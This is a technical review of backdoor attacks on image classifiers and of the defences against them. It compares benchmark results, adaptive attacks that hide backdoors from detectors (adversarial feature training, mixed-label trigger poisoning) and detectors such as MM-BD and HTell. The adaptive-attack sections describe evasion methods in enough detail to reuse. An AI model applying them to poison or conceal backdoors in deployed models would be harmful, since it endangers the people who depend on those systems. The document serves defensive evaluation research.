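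BackdoorBench provides a cleaner comparison because it followed each attack separately on CIFAR-10. For defences that filter the training data, the ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate, as they missed more poisoned pictures. For four defences that fine-tune the network, including Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse in its repair mode, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply. (Neural Cleanse can use a recovered trigger to retrain the network.)

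The developers looked closely at ordinary fine-tuning against the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already labelled 99% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, so it had little left to learn from them and its weights hardly changed. At 10%, it labelled only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more. The developers suggest this may be why fine-tuning worked better at the higher rate. If they are right, poisoning more data can make some defences work better, and a test at one rate will not predict the result at another.

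### The same defence on another network

Trap and Replace worked well on DenseNet-121 with CIFAR-100, where the average attack success rate (ASR) was about 7% and clean accuracy about 63%, but on ViT-B/16 the ASR was about 51%. Without a defence, the five attacks were about equally strong on both models, with an average ASR of 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues think the method suits convolutional networks, which is plausible because designers have mostly tested defences on ResNets, which are convolutional.

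Even on MNIST, many defences that preserved clean accuracy on the three convolutional networks lowered it considerably on the transformer, ViT-B/16. But with Metasift on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 had high clean accuracy and an attack success rate near zero.

The way a network was trained can matter as much as its design. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested detectors that need no clean pictures. Designers had rarely tried these detectors on pre-trained models, which other people download and adapt. A buyer without training data most needs to check these models. The benchmark contains more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks. Existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, despite strong reported results. Because the attacks were familiar, the failure again seems to come from the model rather than a new trigger.

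### A consistent score can hide a useless defence

To measure how far a defence's results vary between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment $e$, such as one attack on one network at one poisoning rate, they take the ASR that remains after defence $d$ on each dataset $D_i$. They then calculate the mean $\mu_{d,e}$ over the datasets and average the distances from it:

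$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments and $|D|$ the number of datasets. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 2% on MNIST, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 24%, the distances from it are 22, 14 and 36 points, and the score is 24. A defence that leaves 1% on all three datasets gets the best possible score, 0.

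But the formula includes neither the level of the ASR nor clean accuracy, so a defence that does nothing and leaves the ASR at 99% everywhere also scores 0. A defence that makes every network predict the same non-target class for every image would score 0 too.

This problem arises in practice. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy to between 12% and 15%, and I-BAU reduced it to about 1% or 2%. PDB produced no results on that dataset, so its score can only reflect the two easier datasets. Abad and colleagues warn about all three defences. MADS is still useful for finding defences that work on one dataset and fail on another, as long as readers see it next to the average ASR and clean accuracy.

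Results also vary between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets with a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied a lot for more than half of them, so a single run could make the same defence look good or bad.

### Three detectors and ten poisoned models

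In a separate test, Abad and colleagues evaluated Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN. They poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector identified. They did this on MNIST and CIFAR-100, though Unicorn could not run on MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code.

The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several kinds of network but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. On MNIST they missed both AdvDoor and Narcissus, but those attacks had an ASR of a few per cent at most, so the networks had barely any backdoor to detect.

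The AdvDoor result shows that Neural Cleanse can detect an attack that came after it. AdvDoor uses one pattern for every picture, as Neural Cleanse assumes. The Narcissus result on CIFAR-100 is better evidence of a real gap in detection, because the attack worked there and the same detectors found other backdoors.

But ten models is a small sample. If a detector identifies five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Abad and colleagues also describe only poisoned models in this test. Without clean models, the test can't measure a false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every network would get a perfect score. This is a serious omission, because Neural Cleanse flagged some of Qiu and colleagues' clean networks.

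### How much to blame the default settings

Abad and colleagues suspect that the default settings made some defences look worse than they are. If they are right, this matters most for ImageNet-1K, where NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%. A defender would immediately notice such a drop using only clean images, and would try gentler settings instead of deploying the network. The collapse is therefore stronger evidence that the default settings do not transfer to ImageNet-1K than that the methods cannot work on large datasets.

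Tuning would not solve everything, because a defender who does not know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR. They could adjust NAD until accuracy recovered and still not know whether the backdoor was gone. Abad and colleagues found that most designers had chosen their settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. Testing with default settings is therefore fairer for judging how well a defence would protect a real network than for comparing methods.

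The 16 defences are also less than a tenth of the 183 counted in the literature. Abad and colleagues favoured methods with code that was easy to run, and they admit that the selection could be seen as cherry-picked. A ranking of all 16 would mean little because the defences have different threat models: some of them clean the training data, others repair trained networks and others screen input images.

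Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, avoided the last problem by testing only methods that remove a backdoor from a finished network, using its weights and a small set of clean pictures. They ran 16 such methods against eight attacks, on three datasets and four network designs, in 122,236 experiments. Performance again varied considerably with the conditions, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. The results support Abad and colleagues' main finding with a fairer comparison and over 40 times as many runs, and make it less likely that the earlier finding was due to an unlucky choice of defences.

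## What does a test with an adaptive attacker add?

Abad and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues re-tested defences using published attacks under different conditions. An adaptive attacker instead studies how a particular defence detects backdoors, then builds one that evades it.

### The attacker's problem

Most defences compute some number and compare it with a threshold. Write $S(f)$ for the number that a defence computes for a network $f$, and $\tau$ for the largest value it treats as normal. For Neural Cleanse, $S$ is the anomaly index and $\tau$ is 2. The attacker then wants to solve

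$$\max_f\ \text{ASR}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CA}(f)\ge c,\quad S(f)\le\tau$$

where CA is the clean accuracy and $c$ is the lowest value that the victim would accept. Any backdoor attacker has to meet the first constraint. The second one makes the attack adaptive. An attacker who controls training can build $S$ into the training procedure, while one who can only poison data has to influence it through the choice of pictures and labels.

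*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that finding poisoned examples is ill-defined without any assumption. If a defence stops BadNets and Blend, its assumption holds for those two triggers, but the designer is relying on the broader claim that any working backdoor will push $S$ above the threshold. An adaptive attacker looks for a working backdoor that doesn't, and finding one refutes the claim. Sometimes the attacker can keep $S$ low only by accepting a lower ASR or a lower clean accuracy. The test then measures how much of either the attacker has to give up, which is useful to know even if the backdoor survives.

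"Adaptive" therefore describes an attack in relation to a particular defence. The designer of a later detector can treat an attack built to beat an earlier one like any other published attack.

### Hiding with control of the training

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) carried out this search against detectors that look for poisoned pictures in feature space. In similar work on adversarial examples, researchers had already defeated many defences whose designers had not considered an attacker who knew about the defence.

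Tan and Shokri started from an ordinary backdoor. They put a white 4×4 square on 5% of the training pictures, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs and two network designs, VGG and DenseNet. They then trained each backdoored classifier further alongside a second network, the discriminator $D$, which sees a picture's features $H(x)$ and guesses whether the picture has a trigger. The classifier minimises

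$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\ell_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

where $B(x)$ is 1 for a triggered picture and 0 for a clean one, and $\ell_D$ is the discriminator's error. The first term preserves both the clean accuracy and the backdoor. The minus sign rewards the classifier for features that mislead the discriminator, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The attacker doesn't need to know which statistic a detector will compute, because the training removes whatever differences the discriminator can find.

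Spectral Signatures, followed by retraining, reduced the ordinary backdoor's ASR to between 0.0% and 1.5%. Against the adaptive version, the ASR stayed between 89.9% and 97.3%. On CIFAR-10, the method failed to remove 47% of the poisoned pictures with one network and 63% with the other. Deleting the same number of pictures from the class at random would have left about 54%, so the outlier scores were practically useless for finding the poisoned ones.

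Activation Clustering did no better against the adaptive backdoor, even though Tan and Shokri helped it by always deleting the cluster with the larger share of poisoned data. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor and between 74.3% and 96.2% for the adaptive one.

They also attacked a pruning method from the Neural Cleanse paper, which removes the neurons whose average response differs most between clean and triggered pictures. If the attacker multiplies a neuron's responses by a small number $k$, the difference shrinks by the same factor:

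$$\lvert k\bar z_c-k\bar z_b\rvert = k\,\lvert\bar z_c-\bar z_b\rvert$$

Here $\bar z_c$ and $\bar z_b$ are the neuron's average responses to clean and triggered pictures. Tan and Shokri trained the network to keep working with its backdoor neurons scaled down, using $k=10^{-5}$ on the traffic signs. Although they gave the defender the exact trigger, pruning then removed useful neurons first, so clean accuracy collapsed while the ASR rose.

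The two data-cleaning methods are meant for people who train their own network, but in this experiment the features came from a network that the attacker had trained. A defender with the same pictures could train a new network and use its features, which would probably give the good results that Tan and Shokri found for the ordinary backdoor. So the experiment showed that a network can learn a backdoor without separating poisoned pictures from clean ones, but left open whether an attacker could cause this by poisoning data alone.

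### Hiding with poisoned data alone

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reasoned that poisoned pictures stand apart because the network's response to the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. To prevent this, the attacker adds the trigger to a set of pictures, leaves the correct labels on a random subset, and gives the rest the target label.

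The network can no longer fit the training data with the rule "trigger means airplane". It has to use the trigger and the rest of the picture together, so a frog image with the trigger keeps more of its frog features.

The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensated by using weak, varied triggers in training and a stronger one to activate the backdoor. Their attack Adap-Blend cuts the blended image into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them, at 15% opacity, to each triggered training picture. Half of these pictures keep their correct labels. The attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole image at 20% opacity. Adap-Patch adds one of four partly transparent patches to each triggered training picture, and two thirds of these pictures keep their correct labels. The attacker later activates the backdoor with two opaque patches at once.

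In the main tests on CIFAR-10, every attack used 150 poisoned pictures in the target class, and the adaptive attacks also added the correctly labelled ones. Qi and colleagues ran four feature-space defences, including two later methods, SCAn and SPECTRE. They tried each one with and without image augmentation during training, which affects these defences, and reported the better result. The table gives percentages.

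| | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defence | 99.9 | 89.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Poison removed by Spectral Signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Poison removed by Activation Clustering | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison removed by SCAn | 99.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 100 | 96.4 | 6.9 | 0 |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8 | 5.7 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

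The adaptive attacks add most to the test of SPECTRE. It removed at least 96.4% of the poison from each of the six older attacks in the study, so a designer who used only those attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. The adaptive attacks were hardly needed to expose weaknesses in Activation Clustering and SCAn, because the ordinary Blend attack already got all of its poison past both defences.

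Qi and colleagues varied the number of correctly labelled pictures in Adap-Blend and found that hiding the poison lowered the undefended ASR. With none of these pictures, the undefended ASR was 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the ASR to 9.1%. With 200, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, and the undefended ASR was 74.1%. With 450, the undefended ASR fell to 56.5%. The attacker also has to keep the number of mislabelled pictures low, because the attacks became much easier to detect at 1,000, or 2% of CIFAR-10.

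A similar trade-off appeared with STRIP, which screens incoming pictures. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, STRIP caught 99.0% of Adap-Patch's triggered pictures. When the attacker activated the same backdoor with fainter patches, STRIP caught only 35.0%, but the ASR fell from 97.5% to 59.7%. With a single patch, STRIP caught 5.3% and the ASR was 25.6%. The attacker could therefore still get past STRIP, but making the triggered pictures harder to detect also made the backdoor less reliable.

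The poisoned and clean pictures still differed somewhat in feature space. Qi and colleagues could see this when they used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to find the best dividing line between the two groups. They had made the difference too small for four existing detectors to find, but a better detector might still find it.

The results also depended on the dataset. On Imagenette, SPECTRE removed all the poison from ordinary Blend but none from Adap-Blend, a larger difference than on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, it removed none from either attack, so the adaptive design made no difference to SPECTRE there.

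### How often designers run such a test

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). They contradict this in their introduction, where they claim that designers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence.

The 58% is more credible. Weighting the percentages for the AI and security conferences by the number of papers surveyed from each, 133 and 48, gives 58%. Abad and colleagues also say they recorded for each paper whether its authors tested an adaptive attacker. They may have meant in the introduction that designers almost never run a convincing test, but they don't make that distinction there.

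Still, a paper counts towards the 58% whether its attack was strong or feeble.

### Why a designer's own attack may be weak

Designers know their defence better than anyone, and some have used that knowledge well. Liu and colleagues, for example, worked out how to use decoy neurons to hide a backdoor from pruning before they published Fine-Pruning. But finding an attack that works delays publication, because the designer then has to change the defence or weaken the paper's claims. A designer who believes the defence's assumption may also not think of attacks that violate it.

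An unsuccessful attack is also hard to interpret, because the attacker may have stopped too early. Tan and Shokri needed only 30 passes through the data to evade Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, but 1,000 to evade pruning, ten times as many as they used to train the original network. If they had stopped at 30, pruning would have looked robust. Qi and colleagues needed both parts of their method. When they used weak, varied triggers without any correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE still defeated the attack, so someone who tried only that version could have honestly reported that SPECTRE withstood an adaptive attacker.

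Readers can better judge a test with an adaptive attacker if the paper reports the attack's ASR and clean accuracy without the defence, which part of the defence the attack targets, and how long the search ran.

### Two defences from 2025

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector of triggered pictures designed with adaptive attacks in mind. At every layer of the network, the defender ranks a set of clean pictures by how close their features are to the suspect picture's, and records the rank of the nearest one from the class that the network finally predicts. A real picture of an airplane should stay near other airplanes throughout, while a picture of a frog stamped with the trigger tends to start near the frogs and move towards the airplanes in later layers.

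An earlier version, TED, compared these sequences of ranks with those of clean pictures from all classes. TED-LaST compares them only with clean pictures from the predicted class and gives more weight to layers where that class is clearly separate from the others. It needs 200 clean pictures per class.

Mo and colleagues tested TED and TED-LaST on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean pictures. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that have a trigger with the share of triggered pictures that the detector flags. TED-LaST scored 93.7% against Adap-Blend and 92.9% against Adap-Patch, while TED scored 69.4% and 79.3%. TED-LaST did well against attacks that had defeated older detectors, but Qi and colleagues designed both attacks to defeat clustering in feature space, three years before TED-LaST existed, so neither targets the ranks that TED-LaST measures.

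Mo and colleagues built stronger attacks of their own. These keep the correctly labelled pictures and partial triggers, and add a third trick, making the same trigger lead to different target classes depending on the picture's true class or the trigger's strength. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks that combined all three tricks had an ASR of 79.0% and 84.1%, but clean accuracy fell to about 79%. Qi and colleagues had reached 92.0% with an unpoisoned network of the same design, so a victim might well notice that something was wrong. The attacks meet the ASR requirement but arguably fail the constraint on clean accuracy. They are a better test on German traffic signs, where the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was at least 96.9%.

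The training objective for these attacks has terms for clean pictures, correctly labelled triggered pictures and mislabelled triggered pictures, but none for TED-LaST's ranks or layer weights. A more direct test would penalise the network whenever a triggered picture's sequence of ranks looked unusual for its predicted class, much as Tan and Shokri penalised features that revealed the trigger.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an outside model, CLIP, which is public, was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, and can classify pictures without further training. The defender uses CLIP to score how plausible each training label is. A frog labelled "airplane" gets a poor score, which exposes dirty-label attacks. For clean-label attacks, the defender trains a network on the suspect data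 for five passes and flags pictures whose labels the network has already learned unusually well. The defender then retrains on the pictures that pass both checks and uses CLIP's predictions to correct the network's response to the flagged ones.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5%, this cut the average ASR of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. The attacks are unusually varied, including three clean-label attacks and two that alter only labels. Xu and colleagues also weakened their own defence. With a CLIP model that classified only 7.5% of pictures correctly, the ASR was still only 0.7%. When the CLIP model had a backdoor, the defence did not pass it on.

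Those last two experiments test the assumption that CLIP is accurate and trustworthy by making the defender's tool worse. They don't test an attack adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew this defence would need poisoned pictures with labels that CLIP rates as plausible and that the network learns no faster than ordinary ones. Each condition seems possible to meet separately. Clean-label attacks have plausible labels, and when Qi and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning, which also looks for quickly learned pictures, it isolated none of the mislabelled pictures in Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch. Meeting both conditions at once is harder, because the attacks that got past Anti-Backdoor Learning rely on false labels. None of the 11 attacks in the main comparison was designed to meet both.

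### When the adaptive attack itself fails

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are now common choices for a hard test, but they don't always produce a working backdoor. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, that Tajalli and colleagues measured on a ResNet18 with no defence.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
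| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1 | 66.7 | 41.6 | 20.2 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 54.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 53.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 94.9 |

On Tiny-ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 0.26%. The network misclassifies about 41% of clean pictures, and if those errors were spread evenly over the 199 wrong labels, each label would receive about 0.2% of the pictures, which is barely below the ASR. A defence that appeared to stop this attack would therefore have had no backdoor to remove.

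On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch worked well at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but had an ASR of only 30.1% at 5%, one of the two rates that defence papers use most. The extra correctly labelled pictures may have taught the network to ignore the trigger, though Tajalli and colleagues did not test this. A researcher who tested a defence on the usual dataset at the usual rate would therefore use a much weaker attack than the one that defeated SPECTRE, and might credit the defence for the low ASR.

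Adap-Blend is more dependable, but its results also vary. Researchers need to adjust such attacks for each dataset. Qi and colleagues reached an ASR of 85.7% with Adap-Patch on Imagenette, but only after they made the training patches opaque and poisoned 3% of the data, counting the correctly labelled pictures. Researchers who use published settings on new data should first check that the backdoor works.

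### What a strong test leaves open

If a skilled outsider attacks a defence for months, using a backdoor that works well when there is no defence, and still fails, this is good evidence that the defence works. But it covers only the methods the outsider tried. SPECTRE, for example, had stopped every attack in its comparison until Qi and colleagues added correctly labelled pictures. Ruling out all attackers within stated limits would require a mathematical proof.

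The conclusion also depends on the test conditions. Spectral Signatures removed 10.0% of Adap-Patch's poison with the ResNet-20 that Qi and colleagues used in their main experiment, but 53.3% with a VGG-16. An adaptive attack, like an ordinary one, might fail on one network and succeed on another. Abad and colleagues likewise say that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough by itself to show that a defence works.

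A defence can still be useful after an adaptive attack has beaten it, because an attacker has to know, or guess, which defence to prepare for. SPECTRE detected none of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples, yet when Qi and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find and unlearn the trigger, the ASR fell to 2.2%, close to the 1.7% for BadNets. Adap-Blend kept an ASR of 72.4% after the same procedure. An attacker who expects both defences has to satisfy two constraints at once. Most adaptive tests involve one defence at a time, so they provide little evidence of how much harder that would be.

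## Can post-training detection find unfamiliar trigger types?

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that activates the backdoor on every picture, so it can miss a backdoor with another kind of trigger. Some defence designers have responded by searching for more kinds of trigger. Others examine what a backdoor does to the network instead, hoping that the effect is the same whatever the trigger looks like.

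### Searching for more kinds of trigger

*Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) widened the search to triggers of different sizes and strengths. The defender alters clean pictures until the network misclassifies them, without aiming for a particular wrong label. In a clean network the errors spread over several classes, but in a backdoored network many of them fall on the attacker's target class.

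The defender first changes every pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, which imitates a faint blended trigger. They then keep the half of the pixels the network is most sensitive to and allow larger changes there. They repeat this until less than 3% of the picture is left, at which point the change imitates an opaque patch. At each stage they choose the strength of the change to keep the error rate close to its first-stage value, because a very strong change makes any network's predictions collapse. They reject the network if one class stands out at any stage, using the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse.

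Wang, Shi and colleagues trained 60 backdoored networks for each of six trigger settings on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the probe detected between 93% and 98% of the networks with BadNets or Blend backdoors and 90% of those with WaNet, but only 36.7% of those with input-aware triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected 13.3% of the input-aware backdoors. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but they must cover only the backdoored networks, since a detector that flagged nothing would score 50% on an equal mix of clean and backdoored networks. They give no false-positive rate for the thresholds used, which range from 3.5 on CIFAR-10 to 10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

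The four attacks that the paper calls "unforeseen" date from 2017 to 2021, and the designers knew them. The probe did worst on the input-aware attack, whose triggers differ from one picture to the next. On CIFAR-10, a network backdoored this way still had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, but the threshold was too high to make use of that difference.

In the same experiment, Neural Cleanse flagged 86.7% of the WaNet networks on CIFAR-10 and 40% on German traffic signs, although Nguyen and Tran had found that it could not detect WaNet. Without a false-positive rate, it is unclear whether Neural Cleanse really did better or just had a looser threshold.

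Universal Soldier (2023) starts from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a network misclassify most pictures. This removes the restriction to patches but still relies on one pattern for all pictures. Unicorn (2023) goes further by searching for a transformation $\phi$ as well as a pattern $\delta$ and mask $m$:

$$T(x)=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x)+m\cdot\delta\big)$$

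The defender converts the picture into another representation with $\phi$, adds the pattern there, and converts the result back. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. A trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be a simple pattern in another representation, so a learned transformation can cover more attacks.

A wider search also makes it easier to find a change that makes a clean network misclassify images, so the defender still needs limits on what counts as a trigger. The search can also miss a backdoor. In the ten-model test by Abad and colleagues, Unicorn missed Narcissus, which was already public when Unicorn appeared.

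### MM-BD and the maximum margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoided describing the trigger altogether. Their detector uses the network's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. Write $g_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on picture $x$. The maximum margin of class $c$ is the largest lead that any input can give it over its nearest rival:

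$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

For each class, the defender starts from 30 pictures of random noise, adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the lead, and keeps the best result. The final picture need not contain the trigger or look like anything recognizable, and the defender needs no clean pictures.

MM-BD assumes that the target class will have an unusually large maximum margin. If the target class is airplane, for example, the real airplanes differ in shape, colour and background, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one feature. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, and it has to override the features of the frog or truck it was added to. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

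They support the argument with a simple linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $g_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$. Suppose that the model gives every training picture's label a lead of at least $\tau$. A clean frog $x$ then satisfies $(w_{\text{frog}}-w_{\text{airplane}})\cdot x\ge\tau$. After the attacker adds a trigger $v$ and changes the label, the same picture satisfies $(w_{\text{airplane}}-w_{\text{frog}})\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$. Adding the two gives

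$$(w_{\text{airplane}}-w_{\text{frog}})\cdot v\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone therefore gives "airplane" a lead over "frog" at least twice as large as the lead guaranteed for clean pictures. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Both figures are lower bounds, so a clean class could still have the larger maximum, and a real network is not linear.

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the defender sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the margins of the other classes. This is the null distribution, meaning the range of margins to expect without a backdoor. If $H_0(r)$ is the share of the distribution below $r$ and $K$ is the number of classes, the p-value is

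$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The power $K-1$ accounts for the defender picking the largest of many margins. If $p$ is below 0.05, the defender rejects the network and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

Take an invented ten-class network in which nine classes have maximum margins of 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56 and 60, and "airplane" has 75. The nine have a mean of 50 and a variance of 39. A gamma distribution with that mean and variance has 99.978% of its weight below 75, so

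$$p=1-0.99978^{9}\approx 0.002$$

and the defender rejects the network. If the margin for "airplane" were 62, it would still be the largest, but 96.6% of the distribution would lie below it. The p-value would be $1-0.966^9$, or about 0.27, and the network would pass.

### MM-BD in its designers' tests

Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks and 300 backdoored ones. The five triggers were a faint chessboard pattern, a single altered pixel, two kinds of opaque patch and a blended patch. Each trigger worked either on one source class or on all of them. MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the correct target in 91.3% of the backdoored networks. The lowest rate for any setting was 76.7%.

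Detectors designed for one kind of trigger varied far more in how well they detected different attacks. Among backdoors that worked on every class, Neural Cleanse found 96.7% of the BadNets ones but only 33.3% of the blended ones. PT-RED, which searches for faint changes added to a picture, found all of these backdoors that used a single pixel but only 13.3% of the BadNets ones. Backdoors with a single source class were not a serious problem for MM-BD, because it searches over all possible inputs and doesn't need pictures from that class.

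A p-value threshold of 0.05 should flag one clean network in 20, but MM-BD flagged 4 of the 30 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to estimating the distribution from only nine margins. Leaving out the largest margin probably also makes the estimate too narrow. On CIFAR-100, where it had 99 margins to fit, MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean networks.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also tried four more advanced attacks on CIFAR-10. MM-BD detected all ten WaNet networks and eight of ten input-aware ones. Input-aware triggers differ in their pixels, but the researchers point out that they resemble one another inside the network, which is enough for MM-BD to detect the backdoor. With the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, detection depended on the backdoor's strength. MM-BD found all ten networks when the ASR was 94%, six at 65%, and only one at 11%, though missing backdoors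 in this last group matters less because they hardly worked.

A clean network can also have a large margin. MM-BD tolerated moderate differences in the number of training pictures per class, but it flagged clean networks when one class was far larger than the rest. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also trained a clean network to have a large margin for "truck". The network classified 91.4% of test pictures correctly, but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. An honest trainer would have no reason to do this, but the experiment shows that MM-BD detects a class with an unusually large margin and treats that as evidence of a backdoor.

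### A much less favourable re-test

In May 2026, one research group published two fast detectors and compared both with MM-BD. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, MM-BD detected 35.1% of 1,350 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 19.4% of 232 clean ones. The group had retuned MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and network design.

Some of the attacks in this paper appeared after MM-BD. LOTUS (2024) divides the pictures into groups and uses a different trigger for each. MM-BD found none of 44 LOTUS backdoors. DFBA, also from 2024, edits the weights of a trained network, and MM-BD found 2 of 64 DFBA backdoors. DFBA uses no poisoned pictures, so the network has no repeated pattern to overfit to. LOTUS repeats each trigger less often, which may also reduce overfitting.

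But MM-BD also did badly on old attacks in this re-test, so the age of the attack can't fully explain its poor results. The group planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using eight different patches, and MM-BD detected 8 of 32. Its designers had reported detecting 30 of 30 for BadNets on the same dataset and network design.

MM-BD makes no assumption about the trigger, but its results varied with both the patch and the network. For one patch it found every backdoor in four of the five network designs, and for another it found only 4 of 20. With the same patches on CIFAR-10, it found 28 of 32 backdoors in EfficientNet but 2 of 32 in GoogLeNet. On ResNet50 it flagged 19 of 20 clean networks as backdoored. On ResNet18 it found 5 of 16 backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1% and 1 of 16 at 10%. If overfitting to the trigger explained the margins, the higher rate should have made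 detection easier.

The two teams may have trained their networks differently, and a detector that relies on overfitting could be sensitive to the learning rate or the length of training, but neither team tested this.

The re-test has its own problems. The group was comparing MM-BD with its own methods, and its tables contain errors. In both papers, the overall detection rate for Neural Cleanse is lower than its rate on each of the four datasets, which is impossible. The companion paper, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives MM-BD a detection rate of 34.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, while the head-probing paper gives 20.0% for the same number of networks, with the same false-positive rate and running time. The exact figures are doubtful, but these errors are too small to explain the fall from 91% to 35%.

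### Traces in features and weights

BAN (2024) adds adversarial noise to the network's neurons instead of its input. The defender chooses the noise to cause as many errors as possible, and in a backdoored network these errors tend to favour the target class. Like Unicorn, BAN failed to detect Narcissus in the ten-model test.

BARBIE (2025) examines the later layers of a network. It generates artificial features for each class, measures how strongly the classes compete, and compares the result with the range found in clean networks. It reports only whether the network has a backdoor and does not identify the target class.

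In the head-probing paper's tests, BARBIE detected 87.9% of the 1,350 backdoored networks but also flagged 59.1% of the 232 clean ones. It detected all 44 LOTUS backdoors but flagged 27 of the 44 clean networks tested alongside them. The paper suggests that BARBIE's boundary was too narrow for clean networks trained from different random starting points. All the attacks that can be dated are older than BARBIE, so these tests show a weakness with clean networks rather than with new triggers.

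The head-probing detector, HTell, makes a simpler measurement. The defender feeds $N$ lists of random numbers into the network's head in place of real features and averages the probability $p_{n,i}$ that the head gives class $i$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}$$

Given random features, a clean head should spread its outputs fairly evenly across the classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space assigned to the target class, so more of the random features land there. The defender rejects the network if any class's average output exceeds a threshold. In one test on a ten-class dataset, the threshold was 0.179, whereas perfectly even outputs would average 0.1 per class.

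HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. However, the defender must match the distribution of the random numbers to the network design, using uniform numbers for ResNet18, whose features are never negative, and normally distributed ones for PreactResNet18. Using uniform numbers on PreactResNet18 reduced the detection rate from 98.1% to 57.1%.

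Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, reads the weights of the final layer without running the network. An earlier method, from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looks for a class with an unusually high average weight. When Yu and colleagues tested this earlier method on CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with different patches, it found all 32 backdoors in GoogLeNet and none of 32 in PreactResNet18. They explain that a network can favour the target class by raising its average weight, adjusting only a few weights, or increasing the bias, a constant added to the class's score.

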